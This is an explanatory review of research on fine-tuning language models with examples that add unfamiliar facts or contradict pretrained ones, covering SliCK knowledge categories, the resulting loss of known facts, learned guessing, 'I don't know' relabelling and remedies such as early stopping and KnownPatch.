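# Fine-tuning on examples that conflict with a language model's pretrained knowledge

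## What does it mean for a training example to conflict with what a model knows?

A language model first learns facts and expectations about the world through *pretraining* on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further, for a much shorter time, on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with their answers. Some of these examples state facts that were missing from the pretraining text, and others contradict an answer the model has already learned. Developers encounter both kinds when they update a model's knowledge, or when they train it on answers that people wrote without checking what the model could already answer. Researchers have studied how fast a model learns such examples, how well it retains them, and what other knowledge the training damages. To understand their results, we need to define what it means for a model to know a fact and how adding a fact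 differs from replacing one.

### How a model learns from one example

A language model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. In an illustrative example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the *temperature* adjusts those probabilities before the draw. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

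During pretraining, a program runs through the text and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next. It computes a penalty, the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct next token})$$

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if it gave 0.001. The program then adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. The model learns facts through these adjustments because they improve prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", whose last words are hard to predict without knowing who wrote the book.

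Supervised fine-tuning, which most of this research studies, applies the same loss to new examples. This loss has a stronger effect when the model finds the taught answer unlikely. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it is about ten times larger at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.9. Because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, making the taught answer more likely also reduces the total probability of other answers.

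### Examples that agree, add or contradict

Most experiments represent each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, which makes facts easy to count. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for much of this work, uses EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns triples from Wikidata into questions. For example, the triple (Paris, located in, France) becomes "Where is Paris located?", with "France" as the answer. The task is *closed-book question answering*, in which the model must answer from its weights alone, without any documents.

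If a model stores the triple (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu), a fine-tuning example that gives Honolulu as his birthplace agrees with what the model knows. An example that gives London contradicts it, and learning that example means revising a stored fact. If another model's pretraining text mentioned Obama but never his birthplace, either city would be new to that model, and learning it would add a fact. This example, from Gekhman and colleagues, shows that conflict depends on both the example and the model, since the same sentence can contradict what one model knows and be new to another.

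Whether an example contradicts a model's knowledge is separate from whether it is true. London is false in both cases, but it contradicts only one of the models. A true statement can also contradict a model. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) mentions Pluto, which astronomers stopped counting as a planet. A model trained on older text would hold the earlier classification, so the correction would contradict it just as a falsehood would.

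The loss depends only on the probability of the target answer, so it can be the same whether training adds a fact or replaces one. If both models give "London" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 in each case. The models differ in the rest of their *pretrained prior*, the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before any fine-tuning. The first model puts nearly all of the remaining probability on Honolulu, and training has to move it from there, while the second spreads it thinly over many cities. Only experiments can show whether this difference makes contradictions slower to learn or more harmful to other knowledge.

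The distinction also determines which facts an experiment can use. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model can have read, but rejected them for two reasons. If a triple's subject and object are both fictitious, it represents only a small part of the new facts found in practice, because most are about subjects that already appeared in the model's pretraining data. If the subject is real and only the object is fictitious, as with Obama and London, training may overwrite a stored fact, and an experiment meant to measure the effect of adding facts would instead measure the effect of revising them. They therefore used real facts and put their effort into identifying which ones the model lacked.

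Clemente and colleagues accepted the first of those drawbacks. They sort facts into familiar, novel and "dissonant" (their word for contradicting), and report that simple classifiers can use activity inside the network to tell the three apart. They had another language model write the novel facts. Given the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, it wrote that Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan. Results from the two designs may differ, because a "new fact" in one study is a missing detail about a subject that may well be familiar, and in another it is an unheard-of name with an unheard-of attribute.

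### Measuring what a model knows before training

Asking a question once is a poor test of whether a model holds a fact, because the answer can change with the wording of the prompt or with random sampling. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ask many times and sort facts by how often the correct answer appears, a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

Their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, was a *base model*, meaning it had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. To get answers in the right format, the researchers began each prompt with four example questions about the same relation, along with their answers. Before asking for the occupation of the geneticist Ron Konopka, the prompt gave the occupations of four other people, including the film director Nicolas Roeg. The choice of examples could change the answer, so they repeated this with ten random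 sets of four. For each set, they recorded the greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question and more than 15 million across the dataset.

They use these attempts to estimate *P*<sub>Correct</sub>, the fraction of answers that are right, separately for the greedy and the sampled answers. They then use these estimates to define four categories, each shown here with a question from their data.

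| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Question and correct answer | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | Belmopan on some prompts, Punta Gorda on others |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
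| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts all count as Known, so a *known fact* is one the model answers correctly at least some of the time before fine-tuning. In EntityQuestions, 24% of the questions were HighlyKnown for PaLM 2-S, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The shares varied widely by relation. Of the questions about capitals, 61% were HighlyKnown and 8% Unknown, compared with 5% and 53% for birthplaces.

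Just one correct answer in 160 samples is enough to classify a fact as WeaklyKnown. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. This argument is more convincing for a question about a person's spouse than for one about their occupation, where a few common answers are right for many people and a lucky guess would be unsurprising.

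To check the Unknown category, they made sure that no subject or object appeared in both the training and the test questions, so fine-tuning could not supply the answer to a test question. If a fine-tuned model still answered an Unknown test question correctly, the fact had probably been in the model before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on several different mixtures of facts answered at most 3.2% of these questions correctly. The figure was higher when they used fewer than ten prompts per question, which is the main argument for the extra computation that the full procedure takes.

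Later researchers have adapted SliCK's categories. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) apply SliCK to newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and keep only the highest and lowest categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025) studies LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. It merges the middle categories into one. "Known" may therefore mean "always right" in one paper and "right at least once" in another.

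### Where the measurement falls short

SliCK counts a model's correct answers and ignores the pattern of its wrong ones. The four wrong answers that Gekhman and colleagues print for the Benedict question name four different states, as we would expect from a model that doesn't know the answer. But if a model answered "Texas" on all 170 attempts, SliCK would still put the question in the Unknown category, even though the model had a settled answer and teaching it "Hubbard County" would be a correction. A *new fact* in the strict sense is one the model never answers correctly and has no settled answer to. The Unknown category contains these facts along with some number of facts that contradict a settled answer. Using real facts avoids introducing contradictions on purpose but does not guarantee that there are none.

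The scoring somewhat underestimates what the model knows, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. The researchers inspected 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, 2 were right but less specific, and 2 were right but more specific. For example, "Minnesota" would be a true answer to the Benedict question, since Hubbard County is there, but it would be marked wrong.

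A model may also store a fact that it never produces. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes such facts harder to detect because it squares the ratios between probabilities, so a token one tenth as probable as the most likely one comes up one hundredth as often. Drawing more samples at a higher temperature helps, but it can still miss stored facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the candidates by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. The test covered only four relations, chosen because they are hard to guess (spouse,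 manufacturer, record label and author), so the 9% figure can't be applied directly to other material. Still, the sampling missed these facts despite being far heavier than SliCK's.

The gap persists in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) separates two tests that SliCK combines. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model can complete it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It counts as known only if the model also answers four separate questions about it, two in each direction (from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, yet failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Some of that shortfall comes from the strict standard, since missing one of the four questions counts as a failure. Even so, it is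 safest to read "Unknown" as "not retrievable by this procedure". Fine-tuning on such a fact may sometimes make a stored answer retrievable instead of adding a new one.

### Hallucination and held-out facts

In everyday use, a language model *hallucinates* when it states something false. Research on fine-tuning uses the word more narrowly. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This leaves out the most familiar case, in which a model makes up an answer about a fact it never learned. If PaLM 2-S places Benedict in Louisiana both before and after fine-tuning, the answer is false but doesn't count as a hallucination, because fine-tuning did not cause the error.

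*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between wrong answers that come from missing knowledge and wrong answers to questions the model gets right under a neutral prompt. With no training, changing the prompt, for instance by putting a few false answers ahead of the question, produced errors on 4–24% of the questions that the three models tested had answered correctly on every attempt. An error after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that training removed knowledge, because the same weights can produce a right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to another.

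Researchers measure the damage with *held-out facts*, which the model knows but which never appear in the fine-tuning data. They compare the model's accuracy on these facts before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues use only HighlyKnown facts, so accuracy starts near the maximum and a drop is easy to see. Gekhman and colleagues, who introduced SliCK in 2024, used a test set containing all four categories and compared the overall accuracy of differently fine-tuned models. This comparison still works because all the models get almost all the Unknown questions wrong, so any difference between models must come mainly from facts learned in pretraining. A lower score could mean that the model has lost some facts, or that it still has them but fails to produce them. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucinations.

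## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know?

Several researchers suspected that fine-tuning does harm when the examples include answers outside the model's pretrained knowledge. Training a model to give answers it has no basis for might teach it to make answers up.

### The conjecture that fine-tuning teaches guessing

An early version of the idea appears in Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). *Behavior cloning* means training a model to reproduce what a human demonstrator did, and supervised fine-tuning is a form of it. Gao worried about demonstrators who know more than the model. Such people rarely need to ask for information, so the model learns to ask just as rarely and has to fill the gap from its own expectations. If *x* is the person's action and *h* is the information that only the person had, the best imitation gives each action the probability

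$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This amounts to drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's prior and then acting as confidently as if the model had seen it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts inside the network, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. Suppose a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*. If the graph already contains that fact, the model learns to output what it knows. If another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph lacks that fact, the model learns to answer without knowing, even though the answer is correct. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers,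 because the small model stores fewer facts.

When a model is fine-tuned on an answer it does not know, it might simply memorize that one question and its answer, as Yoav Goldberg pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). This does no harm but achieves little, since developers want the model to handle questions outside the training data. If the model does generalize, it learns to invent answers.

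Readers of Goldberg's post objected that this explanation treats the model's store of facts as fixed. If fine-tuning updates all of the network's weights, they argued, it could add "Solo" to the store as pretraining would have done, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie. This objection assumes that fine-tuning adds facts easily and that pretraining doesn't leave the model with a habit of guessing. Later tests have cast doubt on both assumptions.

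The conjecture concerns invented answers to questions that the model could never answer. In the first large controlled experiment, researchers measured a separate effect, whether training on new facts also makes the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

### Training PaLM 2-S on Unknown facts

After sorting their questions with SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets that differed only in their share of Unknown facts, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Every set had 6,142 questions covering the same 12 relations, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels. They chose this size by adding up the size of the smallest SliCK category in each relation, so that any one category could fill a whole set. Within each set, the share of Unknown facts was the same for every relation. The researchers then trained all of PaLM 2-S's weights for 50 *epochs*, or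 passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly.

They tested each model on 10,481 questions about other subjects. A third of these were Unknown, so a model that made perfect use of its existing knowledge would have scored about 67%.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then, in every mixture, the model had fitted most of the Known examples in its training set but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. With further training it gradually fitted the rest, and its accuracy on new questions fell. The fall was larger when the training set contained more Unknown facts.

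This result alone doesn't show that Unknown facts do harm, because every set was the same size, so sets with more Unknown facts had fewer Known ones to learn from. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on what was left. When performance peaked early in training, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets scored well below those trained on the reduced ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Long training on Known facts alone lowered scores very little. The damage therefore depends on fitting the Unknown examples and can't be explained by the length of training alone.

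To put a size on the effect, the researchers recorded test accuracy after every epoch for every mixture and fitted a linear model:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{kn}\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} + \beta_{unk}\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and N<sub>kn</sub> and N<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model answers correctly at that point. The best fit gave β<sub>0</sub> = 36.9, β<sub>kn</sub> = +7.3 and β<sub>unk</sub> = −8.3, in percentage points. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

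For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the linear fit predicts a score of about 40.6% (36.9 + 3.65) when the model has fitted only the Known half, and 36.4% when it has fitted the Unknown half too, a drop of 4.15 points. In the experiment, the model trained on this mixture scored 43.0% at its early peak and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the predicted drop is close to the measured drop of 4.2 points.

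Training on relations such as where a place is located also made the model worse at seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of the training data, including who founded an organization, who wrote a book and who performed a song. On these questions the coefficients shrank to +3.2 and −3.0, with an R² of 0.95, and the largest drop was about 6 points instead of 14. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned a general habit of answering without grounds, as Schulman proposed. This is reasonable evidence, though weight changes that disturbed stored facts indiscriminately would also hurt performance on untrained relations.

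### Which training examples help most

Gekhman and colleagues also built training sets from a single SliCK category each, and compared the results with those from a set that kept the dataset's natural proportions. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the early peak and after 50 epochs.

| Fine-tuning set | All questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
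| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

In the row for Unknown facts, PaLM 2-S's accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on Unknown facts alone. Both figures come from fine-tuned models, so the drop measures the accuracy lost by training past that peak.

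WeaklyKnown facts, the category closest to Unknown, did similar but milder damage.

Long training on Unknown facts did, however, raise accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from 6.5% to 12.2%. The model's most likely answers to these questions had been wrong, so training that displaced them may have helped. The gain is small next to the drops in accuracy elsewhere.

Training on HighlyKnown facts alone avoided the harm from Unknown facts but did not give the best results. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave almost ten points higher accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions than training on HighlyKnown facts did, and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown questions. Over 50 epochs, its accuracy declined too little to be statistically significant. Training on the natural mixture did equally well at its early peak, presumably because the mixture contained enough MaybeKnown facts, but its accuracy then fell.

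The size of the gradient may explain why. A HighlyKnown fact produces almost no gradient, so there is little to learn. An Unknown fact produces a large one, but nothing stored in the model connects the question to the answer, so training has to build that connection. A MaybeKnown fact lies in between. The connection exists but works only with some prompts, and training can strengthen it. What the model learns this way seems to carry over to other facts it holds with the same uncertainty.

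Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining. They also think it does more than adjust style or format, contrary to what some researchers had proposed, because the choice of examples changed how much of that knowledge the model could use.

### Stopping early, filtering and saying "I don't know"

These results suggest two simple precautions. A developer can stop training at the early peak, before the model has fitted many Unknown facts, or filter those facts out beforehand. Either step avoided most of the damage on this task. However, early stopping is harder to apply when a model is learning many tasks that peak at different times. Filtering requires testing the model on every example, and it discards examples that could teach the model to answer "I don't know".

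Gekhman and colleagues tried to make use of those examples by replacing the answer to each Unknown question in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know". At its early peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6% and still got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling seems to have removed the late decline in accuracy.

The ordinary model's 43.0% is not directly comparable with the relabelled model's accuracy, because the ordinary model answered every question. The relabelled model answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, fewer than the ordinary model, so some of its "I don't know" replies must have covered facts that it could have produced. It also gave wrong answers to only about 22% of all questions, against 57% for the ordinary model. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong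 answer does.

According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models applied the general lesson by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining. The original experiment used only one model and short factual answers, but Kaplan and colleagues later found the same kind of damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

### Where the made-up answers come from

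Schulman's conjecture was about questions that a model can't answer, so the facts PaLM 2-S lost are only indirect evidence for it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested it more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They scored each question by how badly the pretrained model did on it after seeing a few examples, and studied how a fine-tuned model responds as questions become less familiar.

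Their hypothesis begins with the training loss. When a model has nothing stored that links a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

In this formula, s<sub>i</sub> is the target for unfamiliar example *i*, and P is the single distribution over answers that the model uses for every unfamiliar example. In supervised fine-tuning, the formula reaches its minimum when P matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that models would learn to guess from this distribution during training, and would do the same whenever a later question was unfamiliar.

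They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C, in equal numbers. A model that spreads its guess evenly over all four letters has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, on each unfamiliar question. In the second set, it can reduce that loss to ln 2, or 0.69, without learning any facts, by splitting its guess evenly between B and C.

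The trained models behaved as predicted. Both favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers shifted toward guessing all four letters equally, and the model trained on the altered set shifted toward B and C.

Kang and colleagues examined the use of "I don't know" more closely with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. When they trained a model on the true answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they changed the answers to the unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know", the model increasingly said that instead. As a control, they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions. This model also learned to say "I don't know", but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. The benefit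 therefore comes from applying the label to unfamiliar questions, which again requires finding out what the model knows.

Goldberg had argued that *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, would discourage models from making up answers because made-up answers usually score badly. Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the scoring. They gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining to answer also scored −3, models guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when declining scored 0, they declined. This is because a random guess among four choices scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

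This is good evidence for Schulman's account of how models behave when they have no answer. It does less to explain why PaLM 2-S lost facts, since Kang's models still got most of the familiar questions right. A blind guess would displace a known answer only if the model started treating familiar questions as unfamiliar.

### Confident answers about people the model has never seen

Readers of Goldberg's post had assumed that pretraining does not leave models with a tendency to guess. Testing this requires knowing exactly what a model was trained on, which is impossible with text from the web. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Their standard model, which had 44 million parameters excluding word embeddings, was trained on biographies of 64,000 people. Each person had a unique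 name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The wording varied so that the model had to learn the facts and not just memorize sentences.

The researchers compared the model's loss with a *no-knowledge baseline*, which is the loss of an ideal model that has the overall frequency of each university or employer but no information about any individual. When they gave the trained model the names of people who had never appeared in its data, its loss was higher than this baseline, meaning that its predictions were worse than if it had relied on the overall frequencies alone.

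An invented example shows how this can happen. With 100 equally common universities, a model that spreads its probability evenly assigns 0.01 to the correct one, for a loss of 4.6. If it instead assigns 0.9 to one wrong university and spreads the rest evenly, the correct one gets about 0.001, and the loss rises to 6.9. Zucchet and colleagues' model began to make confident errors of this kind at the same stage of pretraining as it gained knowledge of its training examples, although it remained less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had learned.

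Even for a name they had never seen, these models assigned more probability to some universities than to others. Teaching them a new person's university therefore meant moving probability away from some other university, much as a correction would. This suggests that the difference between adding a fact and replacing one may be partly a matter of degree.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people only. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. With continued training, the model eventually learned the new facts. Mixing in biographies from pretraining, a method called *replay*, helped the model recover some of what it had lost but didn't prevent the initial drop. At the low point, the loss on the original people approached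 the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero, so some old facts survived.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared in pretraining, but rarely. Its accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no rapid collapse. That fits the results for PaLM 2-S, where MaybeKnown facts improved the model and Unknown facts damaged it. In both cases, training on partly learned facts strengthened them and did little damage to the model's other knowledge.

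The timing is harder to reconcile. PaLM 2-S lost little before its early peak, which came after roughly 240 to 480 steps of 128 examples each. Even when trained only on Unknown facts, it still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at that point. Zucchet's model had collapsed within a similar number of steps, but its learning rate was three times as high, and it was a tiny network whose only knowledge was a list of people with interchangeable attributes. A large model's best-known facts appeared in many contexts during pretraining, which may make them harder to dislodge. The small model shows that damage can come before learning, but it isn't a reliable guide to how soon developers should expect that damage in practice.

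### When a whole kind of fact is unfamiliar

Gekhman and colleagues had kept the share of Unknown facts the same in every relation, so they couldn't tell whether the distribution of those facts across relations matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people with names like Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, on biographies of 2,000 of these people, which made those people known to the model. They then used half of the 2,000 for fine-tuning questions and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown.

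Dang and colleagues trained a baseline model only on questions about known people. For each of four other models, they replaced the questions about one kind of fact, such as majors, with questions about unknown people. They trained every model for three epochs, then tested it on the held-out people and on real questions from EntityQuestions that the original Qwen model could answer at least some of the time.

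| Kind of fact replaced with unknown people | Accuracy on that kind: baseline → after replacement | Accuracy on real questions (baseline 19.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% → 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% → 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Major | 51.9% → 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% → 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell by more than half in every case. Accuracy on the other three kinds, for which training still used known people, fell only slightly. Accuracy on the real questions also fell, but the baseline scored only 19.9% on them, so the additional drop was 2 to 6 points.

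Dang and colleagues then varied the proportion of unknown people within one kind of fact from 5% to 100%. When they kept the remaining known examples, accuracy declined gently at first and dropped sharply only once unknown people made up most of the examples. When they removed the known examples, so that the model saw only unknown people for that kind of fact, accuracy fell steeply even at the lowest proportions. A few unknown examples of one kind of fact therefore did more harm alone than a larger number mixed with known ones.

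Removing the known examples also gives the model less practice with that type of question, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because accuracy on the real questions fell as well. The result suggests to developers that the overall percentage of new facts in a dataset can be misleading. If a dataset contains only a few new facts but they all concern one company's internal product codes, for example, the model has no familiar examples of that kind to keep its behavior stable.

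The pattern held for several other models. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell by 50% relative to the baseline in Llama-3.2-1B, by 81% in Qwen3-8B and by 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, so larger models were not protected. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 52% after a single epoch. The loss was much larger and came much earlier than in PaLM 2-S. One likely reason is that the test facts were about invented people, and the model had read only 5 to 50 rewordings of each person's biography. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts, using four relations from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by 37%.

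The harm also depended more on the wording of questions than on their meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested variants of each task on known people. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task, by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, and by 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in quite different words.

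Dang and colleagues looked for a cause in *attention*, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They measured how much weight the model gave to the person's name as it began its answer. The more unknown people a model had trained on, the less weight it gave to the name, and the more known questions it got wrong. Attention to the name fell most steeply when a kind of fact was wholly unfamiliar.

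This would connect the lost facts with Kang's blind guess. Someone who answers "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" without using the name can only guess a common major. A model that learns to do this for unfamiliar people, and then does the same whenever it meets similar wording, will also give wrong answers about familiar people.

Dang and colleagues tested the link by adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their values before fine-tuning. The penalty considerably reduced the damage, both on the affected kind of fact and on the real questions. On the real questions, however, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. So weaker attention to the name can't be the whole explanation, although changes somewhere in the attention layers do seem to contribute.

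They had more success changing the order of training. In a method they call KnownPatch, they fine-tuned a model first on only unknown people, then on a small batch of known ones. When known examples made up 20% of the data, the model answered the biography questions almost as accurately as one trained only on known people. Shuffling the same examples together gave clearly worse results. The patch also improved accuracy on kinds of fact that it didn't include, so it must do more than restore particular answers.

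Zucchet and colleagues also examined attention and found that it hardly changed during fine-tuning in their small models. They could reproduce the collapse in a simple network without attention, so they attribute it to the *feed-forward layers*, which appear to store facts. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model through fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared models trained on unknown people with a model trained on known ones. Training on known people increases attention to names, so part of the decline that Dang and colleagues report may reflect a rise in the model trained on known people rather than a drop in the others. Other researchers have since tested the competing explanations more directly.

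## Is contradicting a known fact harder and more damaging than adding a new one?

Most of the experiments so far taught models facts that they lacked. When an example contradicts what a model already knows, training has to weaken the stored answer as well as strengthen the new one. Models seem to learn contradictions more slowly than new facts. It is less certain that contradictions do more harm to unrelated knowledge, because the main evidence comes from small, old models, and new facts have done serious damage in other experiments.

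### How far training has to move the probabilities

An example with invented numbers shows where the difficulty might come from. Suppose a model gives the true capital of a country a probability of 0.95, and developers train it to name a false capital that starts at 0.0001. They also train it to name the county a small town is in. The model doesn't know the county, so its best guess has a probability of only 0.2, and the correct answer starts at 0.02.

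The network computes a score, or *logit*, for each possible token. The *softmax* function then converts these logits, written *z*, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gap between two answers' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The true capital leads the false one by ln(0.95/0.0001), or about 9.2. The best guess for the town's county leads the correct county by ln(0.2/0.02), or about 2.3. Training has to close this gap before greedy decoding will produce the new answer.

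Each training step moves the logits against the gradient of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for the taught answer and 0 for every other token, so training pushes the taught answer up and all the others down.

| | False capital | Correct county |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of the leading answer | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Starting probability of the taught answer | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
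| Loss | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Logit gap | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| First upward push on the taught answer | 0.9999 | 0.98 |
| First downward push on the leading answer | 0.95 | 0.2 |

The first training step pushes the taught answer up almost equally hard in both cases. The gap is four times as wide for the capital, but training makes up for part of this by pushing down strongly on the original answer, which holds nearly all of the probability. If training could adjust the logits directly, in small steps of a fixed size, the false capital would need between two and three times as many steps as the county to become the most likely answer. Real training adjusts weights that the network also uses for other facts, so each extra step could disturb those facts.

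Most of the extra distance in this example comes from the false capital's low starting probability, and little from the strength of the stored answer. If the correct county had also started at 0.0001, its gap would have been 7.6, close to the false capital's 9.2. A fair comparison between contradictions and new facts should therefore use answers that start out equally improbable. Otherwise, it may only show that improbable answers are harder to learn, whether or not they contradict anything.

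### Teaching GPT-2 to contradict what it has learned

Clemente and colleagues directly compared contradicting known facts with adding new ones. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, open models from 2019 to 2021 with roughly 0.1, 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Their main source was CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 short statements that includes false alternatives to true facts.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 2,000 facts to serve as its old knowledge. In a second stage, they taught it 1,000 new facts and checked how many of the old ones it still recalled. To study contradictions, they added a third stage with examples that contradicted the facts from the second stage. None of these examples concerned the 2,000 old facts, so learning them did not require the model to change any of those facts.

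GPT-2 small still recalled about 93% of the old facts after learning 1,000 new ones, but only 18% after learning 1,000 that contradicted known facts. Even ten contradictions reduced recall to 11%.

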